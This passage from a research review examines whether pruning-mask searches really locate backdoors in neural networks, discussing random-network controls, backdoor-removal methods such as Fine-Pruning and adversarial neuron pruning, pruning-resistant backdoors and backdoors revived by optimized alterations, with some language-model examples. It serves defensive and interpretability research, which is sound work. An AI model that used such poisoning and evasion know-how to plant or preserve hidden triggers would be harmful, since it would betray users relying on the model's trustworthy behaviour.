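A real trigger detector could also weaken, since winning tickets tend to sit in sharp minima. One could distinguish these explanations by refreshing only the normalization statistics and measuring, before and after, the shares of ordinary and triggered images assigned to the target class. If both shares were high and fell together, the ticket was mostly assigning the target class regardless of the image. If the share of ordinary images was low from the start, the ticket was detecting the trigger.

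### Sufficiency, use and exclusive location

The experiments moderately support *sufficiency*, but only for the ticket's retrained weights. The nonzero trigger sizes and the tickets from balanced clean-label data suggest that at least some tickets respond to the trigger rather than always naming the target class. How strongly they respond is unknown without the share of ordinary images they assign to that class. The experiments don't show that the same 140 weights would be sufficient with the values they had in the dense network. An unretrained one-shot ticket that assigned few ordinary images to the target class would show that.

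Chen and colleagues did not test *use*, since they never measured what the 140 connections do inside the dense network when a trigger appears. In their tickets too, pruning may have removed signals that cancel each other. The large weights that survive are reasonable places to start looking, but the dense network may respond to the trigger mainly through other weights.

The comparison of pruning methods counts slightly against *exclusive location*. Repeated magnitude pruning, one-shot pruning and SNIP all produced winning tickets, and they probably keep different sets of connections because they rank weights by different criteria or at different times. Chen and colleagues don't report how much these sets overlap. If the overlap is small, many different sets can carry a response to the trigger after training, so finding one of them is little reason to think the backdoor is located only there.

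## Do mask searches find less in networks that never learned the task?

One way to measure how much a mask search itself contributes is to run it on a network that never learned the task. If a search gets a high attack success rate from a poisoned network, but does equally well with a network that never saw the trigger, its success is no evidence of where the backdoor is in the poisoned network. The usual version of this test is the *random-network control*, which repeats the search on the same architecture with random weights. Ramanujan and colleagues, among others, found masks that make random networks classify images well, so we shouldn't expect the random network to score at chance. The relevant result is how far it scores below the trained network. Researchers have run this control on language, vision and speech models, with mixed results, but apparently not on backdoors.

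### Arbitrary labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a related control for probes, the small classifiers that Cao and colleagues wanted to replace with masks. Hewitt and Liang kept the trained model but changed the task to one the model could not have learned. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, labeling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so "dog" might always be tag 12 and "run" tag 31. A probe can get these labels right only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

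In a test on ELMo, an early language model, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the arbitrary ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes do about equally well on the real task, but the larger one's high score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the larger probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on arbitrary tags to 80.6% and barely lowered its accuracy on real ones.

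The control task and the random-network control can disagree. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compared two ordinary probes with a method that puts learned vectors in front of the text and reads the answer from GPT-2's output. On a random GPT-2, this prompting method tagged 13.1% of words correctly, hardly better than always giving the most common tag (12.6%). The probes scored 38.8% and 47.9%, so prompting seemed to learn the least by itself. On the trained GPT-2, however, prompting learned arbitrary tags best, at 74.5%, which made it look the least selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline and treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property.

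Li and colleagues then ran the control task on the random GPT-2. Accuracy fell sharply for all three methods, to 7.7% for prompting. Evidently a trained network makes even arbitrary labels easier to learn, presumably because its features are useful for many tasks it wasn't trained on. So a mask search that does better on a backdoored network than on a random one hasn't necessarily found a backdoor circuit, because it might also be able to build a trigger detector from a network trained only on clean images.

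### Learned masks in a reset BERT

Cao and colleagues ran the random-network control on learned masks. They froze the language model BERT and searched for a mask over its neurons while training a small output layer for each task. They did this for three versions of BERT: the ordinary pretrained model, one with only the encoder reset to random values, and one with both the encoder and the word embeddings reset. The encoder is the part that combines words in context, and the word embeddings are the vectors that BERT looks up for each word.

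| Task | Pretrained | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Named entity recognition | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

Dependency parsing means working out which other word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically, and what the relation is. Named entity recognition means finding the names of people, places and organizations. All scores are out of 100.

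Cao and colleagues conclude that their search finds properties a model has and doesn't find them in a random model. The parsing results support this fairly well, since resetting the encoder lowered the score by about 33 points. The tagging score fell by only about 6. They point out that the reset encoder still has its word embeddings, which should help with tasks that depend mainly on the word itself. Many words are nearly always the same part of speech, whereas parsing depends on how the words in a sentence relate to each other. Even when the embeddings are random too, each word still has its own vector, so the output layer can learn which vectors go with which tags.

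The small gap for tagging means that a high tagging score is weak evidence about what BERT's encoder learned, because the search can do nearly as well without that learning. The encoder may still have learned something about parts of speech.

Detecting a patch trigger is probably more like tagging than parsing, because recognizing a fixed patch doesn't require relating different parts of the image. Even a random first layer will usually respond differently to the same image with and without the patch, so a mask only has to keep weights that carry that difference to the target class. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, had a similar problem with handwritten digits. Retraining the whole output layer of their small network gave excellent results even when the rest of the network was random, so they had to narrow the path to the output to make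 the test informative. A mask search with many weights to choose from may likewise do well on a patch in almost any network.

Cao and colleagues trained a new output layer along with each mask, and that layer must account for some of the success with reset models. A backdoor search wouldn't need a new output layer, which is one reason to expect lower scores from a random network there.

The results also depend on how sparse the mask is. When Cao and colleagues used the highest penalty for keeping weights, the model with the reset encoder overtook the pretrained one on tagging (86.1 versus 84.9) and on names (57.6 versus 50.7). The pretrained model stayed ahead on parsing (74.5 versus 53.7). They think this penalty makes the mask too sparse. With so little of the encoder left, both models may have been relying mostly on the word embeddings. Winning Trojan tickets are also extremely sparse,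 so a comparison at a single sparsity could easily mislead.

The masks also differed in where they kept weights. In the reset encoder, the kept weights were spread evenly across the layers, while in the pretrained model they were concentrated in earlier layers for tagging and later layers for names. So the masks might distinguish a trained network from a random one when the scores don't.

### Random networks with separate subtasks

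Lepori and colleagues used the control to check whether networks break a task into parts. They trained ResNet-50 image classifiers and small BERT models to pick the odd one out of four items, using rules that combined two subtasks. In one visual version, three of the four pictures showed a shape that was both inside another shape and touching it. They then froze the network and learned a mask for one of the subtasks. They tested the subnetwork on examples that required that subtask and on examples that required the other one. They also deleted the subnetwork and ran the same tests on the rest of the network.

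If a network handles the two subtasks separately, the subnetwork found for one should do better on that subtask than on the other, and the network left after deleting it should do the opposite. The trained networks generally showed this pattern, although the deletion results were mixed for some of the visual tasks.

When Lepori and colleagues repeated the mask search on random networks, it again produced subnetworks that favored the target subtask. They compared how strongly the subnetworks favored it in trained and random networks, and counted differences as significant at the 5% level:

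| Comparison of trained and random networks | ResNet-50 | BERT-Small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subnetwork running alone | 0 of 6 significant | 3 of 4 significant |
| Network after deleting the subnetwork | 3 of 6 significant | 4 of 4 significant |

Running the subnetwork alone therefore did not reliably distinguish a ResNet-50 that had learned the task from one that hadn't. A winning Trojan ticket passes the same test by responding to the trigger when run alone.

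The deletion results distinguished trained networks from random ones better. Deleting the subnetworks from random ResNets left accuracy on both subtasks at chance (25% with four items), whereas in the clearest cases the trained ResNets did much better on the other subtask than on the target. After the deletion, random BERT models often did well on the target subtask and badly on the other, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the subtasks had separate parts. Lepori and colleagues call this surprising, and the reason is unclear.

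They conclude that their main results reflect the internal mechanisms of trained models and are not "epiphenomenal artifacts" of training masks. The deletion results support this for seven of the ten comparisons. They acknowledge that the results for the other three (both subtasks of the inside-and-touching rule and the counting subtask of another rule) don't differ significantly from a random model's.

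Even the seven are less decisive than they look. An untrained ResNet presumably can't do either subtask, so it would be at chance after losing almost any set of weights. The researchers also tuned the mask settings only on the trained networks. For each one, they tried up to 24 combinations and, among those that gave an accurate subnetwork, kept the one for which deletion best separated the two subtasks. They then reused these settings on the random networks. Some of the difference after deletion could therefore come from choosing the settings by that measure.

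Béna and Goodman studied a network with two modules that each saw one digit. They used a search like edge-popup to look for masks that would let the network name one of the digits with 5% of its weights. They report briefly, without figures, that the masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on random ones.

### Newer controls, 2025 and 2026

The most direct recent test of learned masks is on speech. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, learned masks over both the weights of a model and the connections between its components. They applied the method to two pretrained speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, and to random versions of both. In the random versions the output layer was random and frozen as well, so any ability had to come from the masks. These were the accuracies on test data, in percent:

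| Task | HuBERT, pretrained | HuBERT, random | Wav2Vec, pretrained | Wav2Vec, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vowels | 89.2 | 77.3 | 85.6 | 74.3 |
| Consonants | 79.4 | 57.4 | 81.2 | 57.6 |
| Spoken keywords | 91.4 | 79.7 | 94.1 | 78.1 |
| Emotions | 63.5 | 58.4 | 64.0 | 58.5 |
| Fake speech | 96.0 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 89.0 |

Wei and colleagues argue that if the search merely built circuits out of noise, the random models would have done as well as the pretrained ones. The pretrained models did do better, so pretraining contributes something. But the masks raised a random Wav2Vec's accuracy from about 7%, the chance level for 15 vowels, to 74.3%. The full pretrained Wav2Vec with a trained output layer scored only 55.3%. A large part of what the search found in the pretrained models could therefore have come from the search itself.

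About nine in ten recordings in the fake-speech dataset are fake, so a model that always answered "fake" would score around 90%. The near-identical scores for Wav2Vec may therefore mean only that neither circuit learned much. In a backdoor experiment, a subnetwork that always gives the target class would hide a difference in the same way.

How much a search finds in a random network depends heavily on how flexible the search is. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a way to find features in single dimensions of a language model's activity without training. In random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, it found none of the 175 features tested, and in a random Mistral 7B it found 11. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a far more flexible search to test whether networks implement a given algorithm. They learned a map between the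 algorithm's variables and the network's activity, changed the activity, and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. With sufficiently complex maps, random language models passed this test 100% of the time on a task of completing sentences with the right name.

Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed. This suggests that when a powerful search succeeds in every network, comparing how powerful it has to be to succeed is better than comparing final scores. For a backdoor, that measure could be the smallest number of weights with which a mask reaches a 90% attack success rate.

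*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a general case for such controls. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper proposes testing findings against networks that are randomized, partly randomized, or partly trained. A partly trained network could be useful here if the network learns ordinary classification before it learns the trigger, because a copy saved in between would have most of the final network's features but no backdoor.

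*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a weaker control, comparing each of 75 language model circuits with 100 random subgraphs of the same size from the same trained model. Every circuit outperformed all of its random counterparts, and the paper cites this as part of its evidence that the circuits are not artifacts of the extraction procedure. But a circuit optimized by a search should outperform random ones even in an untrained network, as supermasks do, so the search could still have created the ability.

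### Poisoned, clean and random networks

Literature searches found no comparison like this for backdoors, in either random or clean networks. Chen and colleagues' runs on clean data come closest, but those also removed the trigger from the retraining data. A proper test would train one network on poisoned data, train another on the same images without the trigger, and leave a third with random weights. Researchers would then freeze all three and search each for a mask that makes the network respond to the trigger.

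The search should reward masks that make the network assign triggered images to the target class and ordinary images from other classes to any class but the target. A mask that makes the network always output the target class would then fail. This objective also allows a fair comparison with the random network, because it doesn't require classifying ordinary images correctly.

Each search needs the same budget of kept weights, training images, steps and restarts. The researchers should also tune the settings separately for each network, with the same number of attempts, and recompute the normalization statistics for every subnetwork. *Refit the Probe* (2026) is a good model, although it concerns probes. Its control probes had the same capacity and budget as the real ones and used ten random shufflings of the labels across three training runs of the model. On a task where guessing gives 50%,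 average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored almost 100%.

The researchers should run every search twice, with the real trigger and with a patch that none of the networks ever trained on. The new patch plays the part of Hewitt and Liang's arbitrary labels. It should have the same size, contrast and position as the real trigger, so that it is about equally easy to detect. A high attack success rate could then come from the following sources:

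| Network searched | Real trigger | Patch never trained on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned | The backdoor, general visual features or the search | General visual features or the search |
| Clean | General visual features or the search | General visual features or the search |
| Random | The search, using random features | The search, using random features |

The researchers also need to check that the full poisoned network ignores the new patch, because a backdoor can respond to patches that look nothing like its trigger. In *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020), a search for triggers in ten backdoored traffic-sign classifiers started from 50 different points for each network. It returned many patches that didn't resemble the original trigger, all equally effective at producing the target class.

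The clean network is likely to be the strictest control. *PatchBackdoor* (2023) altered only the input to several image classifiers, leaving their weights unchanged, and the networks still responded to a trigger 93–99% of the time. Changing the input isn't the same as deleting weights, but the result shows that networks without a trained backdoor can have everything needed to turn a small pattern into a chosen answer.

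Suppose that with the real trigger, the mask search reaches an attack success rate of 98% in the poisoned network and 95% in the clean one. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images outside the target class, so a three-point difference is about 11 standard errors. The difference would be statistically significant, at least for these two subnetworks, but it would hardly matter because the search succeeds almost as well without a backdoor. We could therefore learn very little from the 98% about where the backdoor is in the poisoned network.

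This outcome would show only that this search, with this many weights, is a bad way to locate the backdoor. We already know the poisoned network has one because the full network responds to the trigger. Because both scores are close to the maximum, the next step would be to shrink the masks. If the poisoned network still reached 90% with 200 weights while the clean one needed 5,000, training on the trigger would have left something that makes the search easier.

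Suppose instead that the poisoned network reaches 98% and the clean one only 15%. If the clean subnetwork also classifies 12% of ordinary images as the target class, it barely responds to the trigger. General features and the search would then not be enough to produce the backdoor behavior at this budget, so the poisoned network must be contributing something it learned from the triggered images. A score of 15% in the random network would be much weaker evidence of this, because the search might simply need trained visual features of some kind.

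The patch that nobody trained on helps narrow down what the poisoned network contributes. If the search also reached 98% with that patch, poisoned training might have made the network better at detecting small patches in general. If it reached only 15%, the contribution would be specific to the real trigger. Even then, the network could have learned several features that respond to the trigger, and the search could have combined them in a way the full network never does.

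## Does removing the subnetwork remove the backdoor, and is it the only one?

Deleting a subnetwork tests whether it contributes to an existing backdoor. Running the subnetwork alone doesn't test this, because a mask search can create a response to a trigger in a network that never had one. If a backdoored network stops responding to the trigger after losing certain parts, but still classifies ordinary images correctly, those parts probably contributed to the backdoor. Chen and colleagues don't report deleting a winning Trojan ticket from its dense network, but other researchers have been deleting parts of backdoored networks since 2018, mainly to repair them.

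### Repairing networks by pruning

Gu and colleagues found neurons that were active only when the trigger was in the picture. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a defense on this finding in *Fine-Pruning* (2018). They ran clean inputs through a backdoored network, measured the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deleted the least active neurons first. They stopped once accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by about 4%.

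They tried this on three networks. One recognized faces and had a pair of sunglasses as its trigger, one recognized spoken digits and had a noise pattern, and one recognized traffic signs and had a Post-it note. Deletion alone cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The full defense also fine-tunes the pruned network on clean data:

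| Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | 97.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 99.0% | 98.8% | 77.0% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 84.9% | 87.3% | 99.1% | 28.8% |

The traffic-sign attack had no target class, so any wrong answer counted as a success, which makes it harder to defend against.

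These results locate the backdoor only roughly. The attack success rate fell sharply only after pruning had removed 68–82% of the layer's neurons. The first neurons pruned were inactive with or without the trigger, so much of the deleted set had nothing to do with the backdoor.

Wu and Wang were more selective in 2021. Their observation that small changes to a backdoored network's neurons push it toward the target class led to a pruning method, *adversarial neuron pruning*. It learns a mask m over neurons by making the following as small as possible:

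α·L(m⊙w) + (1−α)·max L((m+δ)⊙w).

Here w is the weights, L is the error on clean images, and δ is a small change to the strength of each neuron. The maximum picks the most harmful such change. The full version also changes the neurons' constant terms. The first part of the formula protects ordinary accuracy, and the second favors deleting neurons where a small change could greatly increase the error. α sets the balance between them.

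The search used 500 clean images and no triggered ones. These are the results for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs:

| Backdoor | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch (BadNets) | 93.7% | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.5% |
| Pattern blended into the image | 94.8% | 93.4% | 100.0% | 0.5% |
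| Different trigger for each image, one target | 93.9% | 92.6% | 98.5% | 0.9% |
| Different trigger for each image, many targets | 94.1% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label patch | 93.8% | 92.7% | 99.9% | 4.0% |
| Faint stripes | 93.6% | 93.4% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Wu and Wang did not retrain the networks afterwards, so the deletions alone account for the change. This is good evidence that the deleted neurons, taken together, were necessary for the dense network's response to the trigger.

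Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, found, however, that the method worked much worse with only ten clean images, because the changes to the neurons no longer pointed clearly to the target class. It also worked poorly on a small VGG network, where they could hardly find a cutoff that both removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. They suggest that deleting a neuron in a small network cuts off a whole channel, including information that ordinary classification needs.

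### A mask and its inverse

If removing a subnetwork stops the backdoor and spares ordinary accuracy, the backdoor may just be more fragile than ordinary classification and break first when a network loses neurons. Researchers can test this by removing a different set of parts. If ordinary accuracy then falls but the backdoor still works, fragility can't explain both results.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, from 2025, builds this idea into the search. Each channel gets two learned numbers between 0 and 1, called a and s, which determine whether the mask and its inverse keep it:

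mask = σ(k(a − ½)) + s·σ(k(½ − a))

inverse = σ(k(½ − a)) + s·σ(k(a − ½)).

With k = 20, σ rises steeply from 0 to 1. For a channel with a = 0.9 and s = 0, the mask is almost exactly 1 and the inverse almost exactly 0, so only the mask keeps the channel. With a = 0.1 and s = 0, only the inverse keeps it. With s = 1, both keep it for any a. The search therefore sorts channels into those that ordinary classification needs, those that the backdoor needs, and a backbone that both share.

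The search has only clean images, so it has to generate substitutes for the trigger. It alternates between two steps. First, it alters each image until the full network changes its prediction and the inverse network makes the same wrong prediction. Then it adjusts the masks so that the pruned network classifies the altered images correctly while the inverse network still gets them wrong.

The researchers tested 288 combinations of attack, architecture, dataset and share of poisoned data. They don't tabulate the attack success rates before pruning. The table gives medians after pruning and expresses lost accuracy as a share of the unpruned network's clean accuracy. The last column shows how far accuracy on triggered images, measured against their correct labels, fell below that clean accuracy.

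| Method | Clean images per class | Attack success after | Clean accuracy lost | Shortfall on triggered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invertible mask | 10 | 4.7% | 9.8% | 28.5% |
| Invertible mask | 100 | 4.2% | 6.5% | 21.2% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 10 | 25.2% | 0.0% | 58.5% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 100 | 16.7% | 0.0% | 56.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 10 | 6.0% | 6.2% | 56.1% |
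| Fine-pruning | 100 | 12.4% | 0.4% | 36.7% |

The invertible mask removed backdoors more reliably than the older methods but reduced ordinary accuracy more. It failed in some cases. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small pieces, a backdoor with a different trigger for each image still succeeded 67–73% of the time. On a subset of ImageNet, an ordinary patch backdoor still succeeded 63% of the time with 100 clean images per class. Settings also mattered. In one traffic-sign network, raising the penalty for selecting channels from 10 to 15 increased the attack success rate from 1.1% to 52.1%.

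The inverse mask is the most interesting part of the design for the question of location, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers don't report how often the inverse network assigns images with the real trigger to the target class. They show that the altered images usually ended up in the target class more often than chance would predict, even though the search wasn't given that class. The mask removed the real backdoor better when this happened more often, so the inverse network probably keeps some of the backdoor.

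The inverse network is also far from an isolated backdoor circuit. The search selected between 0.2% and 13% of channels, depending on the case, and left the rest in the backbone that both networks share. The masks may identify channels that matter more to one task than the other, but most of the backdoor's computation could take place in the backbone.

### Sufficient weights that the model may not use

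Deleting a subnetwork also has the advantage of leaving most of the dense network running, so the result depends less on the absence of other weights than it does when the subnetwork is isolated. An experiment on a language model shows how much the results of the two kinds of search can differ.

In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) tried to remove small groups of related facts, such as that a house is a building, from versions of GPT-2. They learned a mask that selected which weights to delete from the upper half of the model. Training rewarded masks that made the model unsure of the chosen facts, left its predictions for other facts and ordinary text unchanged, and deleted as few weights as possible.

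They measured the results by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. In GPT-2 small, deleting an average of 1.4% of the weights in those layers had these effects:

| Text | Perplexity before | Change after deleting the subnetwork | Change after deleting random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen facts | 162.4 | +590.9 | +24.3 |
| Other facts | 73.2 | −0.2 | +14.6 |
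| Ordinary text | 37.7 | +0.5 | +2.2 |

The random deletions removed the same number of weights from each part of the model, which makes them a good control. The effect also held for 20 other phrasings of the facts. Deleting further weights at random did not restore the facts, as it might have if the loss had depended on a delicate balance among the remaining weights.

Bayazit and colleagues then ran the opposite search, for a sufficient subnetwork, meaning weights that could express the facts on their own. They found one with only 0.2% of the weights. Deleting it raised perplexity by 154 on the chosen facts but also by 83.5 on unrelated facts, so the subnetwork was evidently not specific to the chosen facts. The researchers warn that such a search can find spurious subnetworks, whose weights can compute the facts alone but aren't responsible for them in the full model. A search for weights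 that respond to a trigger on their own could go wrong in the same way.

### How deletion can mislead

A deleted part may have belonged to a route that the backdoor shared with ordinary classification. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) deleted filters, the sets of weights that produce each channel, from backdoored ResNet-18 networks. They measured the effects of each deletion and found that some deletions both raised the error on ordinary images and weakened the backdoor. The researchers assume these filters contain separate parts for the two tasks, but they don't test this.

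They also found that most filters serving the backdoor had larger weights than clean filters of equal importance to ordinary accuracy. This helps explain why backdoors survive magnitude pruning for so long. But some newer attacks produce backdoor filters with small weights, so the pattern isn't a general rule.

A backdoor doesn't need its own neurons, and Liu and colleagues also produced networks in which the same neurons served both tasks. In the face network, the attack success rate began to fall only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. In the speech network, pruning until the attack success rate fell to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor. Because they designed these networks to resist pruning, the results don't show how common such sharing is after ordinary poisoned training.

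Attack success rate can also fall because deletion changes the network's answers without touching the backdoor. In the simplest case, the network assigns triggered images to a different wrong class. Measuring how far accuracy on triggered images falls below normal helps detect this, and it shows a serious problem with fine-pruning. With ten clean images per class, the median attack success rate after fine-pruning was only 6%, but accuracy on triggered images was still 56% below normal.

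Even a full return to correct answers does not prove that the backdoor is gone. Suppose the correct class normally beats the target class by 3 points, and the trigger adds 4 points to the target class. Suppose also that one neuron already adds 2 points to the target class on every image, triggered or not. Deleting that neuron widens the normal margin from 3 points to 5, so the trigger's 4 points are no longer enough. Images that belong to the target class won by 3 points before and still win by 1. Attack success rate drops from 100% to 0% and clean accuracy doesn't change, even though the deleted neuron never responded to the trigger. Measuring the class scores would show that the backdoor remains, because the trigger still adds 4 points to the target class.

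Redundancy creates the opposite error. If two separate routes each add 4 points, the backdoor still works after the loss of either one, and someone who deletes one part at a time will conclude that neither matters. The backdoor may therefore still use a subnetwork even if deleting that subnetwork doesn't disable it. Checking for this requires deleting candidate routes together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of routes.

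### Backdoors that return

A backdoor may seem to be gone when only its original trigger has stopped working. The invertible-mask researchers tested ten repaired traffic-sign networks, without retraining them, on images containing the trigger plus additional optimized alterations. The networks assigned these images to the target class 19% to 98% of the time, and six of the ten did so more than half the time. Two defenses that fine-tune the network instead of pruning it were also vulnerable, with rates of 0.4–71% and 44–94%.

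*PatchBackdoor* showed that optimized alterations can often force a chosen answer even from a network that never had a backdoor, so their success here does not prove that the backdoor was still there. Running the same test on clean networks would show how much of that success to attribute to a surviving backdoor.

Retraining is another way to look for remnants of a backdoor, but fine-tuning on clean data doesn't seem to revive a pruned one. In Liu and colleagues' speech network, the attack success rate was 13% after pruning alone and 2% after pruning and fine-tuning.

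However, a language model can largely recover facts that were removed from it. Bayazit and colleagues removed a set of facts from GPT-2 small and then trained it to answer multiple-choice questions that depended on them. When they trained only a new output layer, accuracy was 14.4 points lower than the unpruned model's and barely above the 20% expected from guessing. When they retrained all the weights, including the deleted ones, the gap was only 3.6 points. When they had deleted whole neurons, retraining all the weights left no gap. Either the retraining rebuilt the deleted information, or other parts of the model still held enough of it to answer the questions.

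Any network can learn a backdoor from poisoned data, so retraining a repaired network on *triggered* images is informative only if we compare its learning speed with a clean network's. If the repaired network relearned its backdoor from 10 triggered images and the clean network needed 500, something useful to the backdoor had probably survived the repair. If both needed 500, the backdoor's return would not be evidence that anything had survived.

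### Different searches, different subnetworks

Even if deleting a subnetwork removes the backdoor, the search may have found only one of several sets of weights that would have worked. For each of three groups of facts, Bayazit and colleagues ran their search three times with the same model and objective but different random seeds. Of all the weights that at least one search selected, only about 3.7% were in all three subnetworks.

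The overlap is low but not accidental. The subnetworks for these facts contained about 1.2% of the available weights on average. If three searches each picked 1.2% at random, the expected overlap would be

0.012³ / (1 − 0.988³) ≈ 0.005%,

so the real overlap is several hundred times larger. The fair comparison is less dramatic, because the selected weights cluster in certain layers and attention heads, and random picks within those clusters would overlap more often.

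In a second comparison, Bayazit and colleagues kept the seed fixed and changed the facts, and the overlap was 3.56%. Two searches for the same facts therefore share hardly more weights than searches for different facts. These shared weights may serve factual recall in general, or they may be easy for this kind of search to pick.

Recent work on language model circuits distinguishes *consistency*, the degree to which different inputs for one task lead to the same circuit, from *specificity*, the degree to which different tasks lead to different circuits. Repeating a search with new seeds is a similar test of consistency. Bayazit and colleagues' weight masks have low consistency across seeds, and the weights they do share aren't specific to the facts. But removing the masks spares other facts, so their effects are very specific. A set of weights can therefore have a specific effect without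 being the only set that has it.

When the researchers masked whole neurons rather than individual weights, the overlap between seeds rose to 34–44%, but the masks were less selective, raising perplexity on other WordNet facts by 22 on average. The individual weight masks also tended to be dense in the same few attention heads, even when they shared few weights. It is therefore reasonable to say that certain heads matter for factual recall, but there is no good reason to single out particular weights within them.

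Lepori and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their subnetworks for the same subtask overlapped heavily, while those for different subtasks overlapped little, as one would expect if each subtask had its own location. But they report this for only one model, chosen from those with the clearest deletion results. They also learned masks deterministically, whereas Bayazit and colleagues sampled masks at random during the search. A more deterministic search may return the same subnetwork every time even if others would work equally well, so high overlap is weaker evidence for a unique subnetwork than low overlap is against one.

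### Cuts and routes

Removal masks can have low overlap even when the model stores only one copy of a fact or a backdoor. Suppose a signal has only one route to the output, which passes through five neurons in a row. Deleting any one of them stops the signal, so five searches could return five different neurons.

If there were five parallel routes instead, each strong enough alone, deleting one neuron would achieve nothing. Searches for *sufficient* subnetworks would then be the ones to return different answers. The two kinds of disagreement point to different structures:

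| Structure | Searches for what to delete | Searches for what works alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One route with several steps | Can disagree completely | Agree on the whole route |
| Several routes, each strong enough | Must cut every route | Can disagree completely |

Bayazit and colleagues' results look more like the first row, since deleting any one of several nearly separate sets suppressed the facts. Deleting the sets together suppressed the facts further, so deleting only one had probably left some of the knowledge in place. Real networks presumably mix both structures.

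Deletion methods that choose neurons by different rules can have similar effects on a backdoor. In Wu and Wang's comparison, fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that are inactive on clean images, cut the patch backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5.3%. Wu and Wang's own method instead deletes neurons that are sensitive to change. It is unknown how many neurons both methods deleted.

### Several true descriptions, or no fact about location?

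In a small enough network, researchers can check every circuit instead of sampling a few. Méloux and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* and found that many different circuits reproduced the network's behavior. The evidence fits several answers equally well, a problem called *non-identifiability*. More searching would not have helped, because all of these circuits pass the test.

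It would be a mistake to conclude that the network has no definite structure. Suppose a trigger adds 4 points to the target class's score through one route and 2 points through each of two others, and needs more than 3 points to force the answer. There are eight ways to choose which routes to keep, and five of them are sufficient:

- the +4 route alone
- the +4 route with the first +2 route
- the +4 route with the second +2 route
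- all three routes
- the two +2 routes without the +4 route.

The first and last of these circuits share no parts, but "the backdoor is in these weights" is true of both if it means only that the weights suffice. A search biased toward small circuits would return the +4 route every time, making the result look unique. Deleting that route doesn't remove the backdoor, because the other two routes together still add 4 points. Stopping the backdoor requires deleting the +4 route and at least one of the +2 routes.

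All five circuits follow from one description: the network adds three contributions and outputs the target class when their sum exceeds 3 points. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* similarly argues that different circuits can implement one mechanism. When they do, each circuit correctly describes part of that mechanism, and the circuits conflict only if someone claims that one of them is the backdoor's only location.

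By contrast, a large random network contains subnetworks for many different backdoors, as Pensia and colleagues' theorem implies, but before pruning it responds to none of their triggers. Its behavior therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these subnetworks over another as an account of how it works. Because the full network has none of these backdoors, there is no fact about where in the network they are located.

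Backdoored networks probably belong with the first case, since they respond to the trigger before anyone prunes them and something inside must cause that. But to show that several circuits describe one mechanism, researchers need an account that predicts the results of deletions they haven't tried. In the three-route network, they could predict the result of every deletion from the three contributions and the threshold, but they couldn't predict that the backdoor survives without the +4 route if they knew only that this route was sufficient.

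## Which tests can show where the full network computes its backdoor?

Researchers can get closer to seeing what a subnetwork does while the full network is running by testing their search on networks where they already know which weights compute the backdoor, moving the candidate weights into a clean network, or comparing activity inside the subnetwork with activity inside the full network. Running the subnetwork alone or deleting it doesn't show this directly.

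### Hiding a subnetwork and searching for it

In *Plant 'n' Seek*, Fischer and Burkholz (2021) hid small subnetworks in random networks and tested whether pruning algorithms could find them. Each hidden subnetwork could perform its task without any training. To hide them, they looked for neurons that already resembled the ones they wanted to plant and rescaled the planted weights to fit, because simply overwriting random weights would have made the planted ones much larger than their neighbors and easy to spot.

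In one task, the network had to sort points into four rings. Edge-popup, the mask search for random networks, found a working subnetwork when it kept half the weights. After Fischer and Burkholz changed it to remove weights gradually, it found a reasonably accurate one with 10% of the weights, but the planted subnetwork was much smaller. Edge-popup found no good subnetwork for two other tasks, in which the network had to output numbers instead of classes, and no other method found a subnetwork that worked without training.

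Retraining made the searches look much better. After ten rounds of pruning and training, plus a final round of training, one method matched the planted subnetwork's accuracy and size on the ring task. On the other two tasks, the methods still needed at least 10% of the weights.

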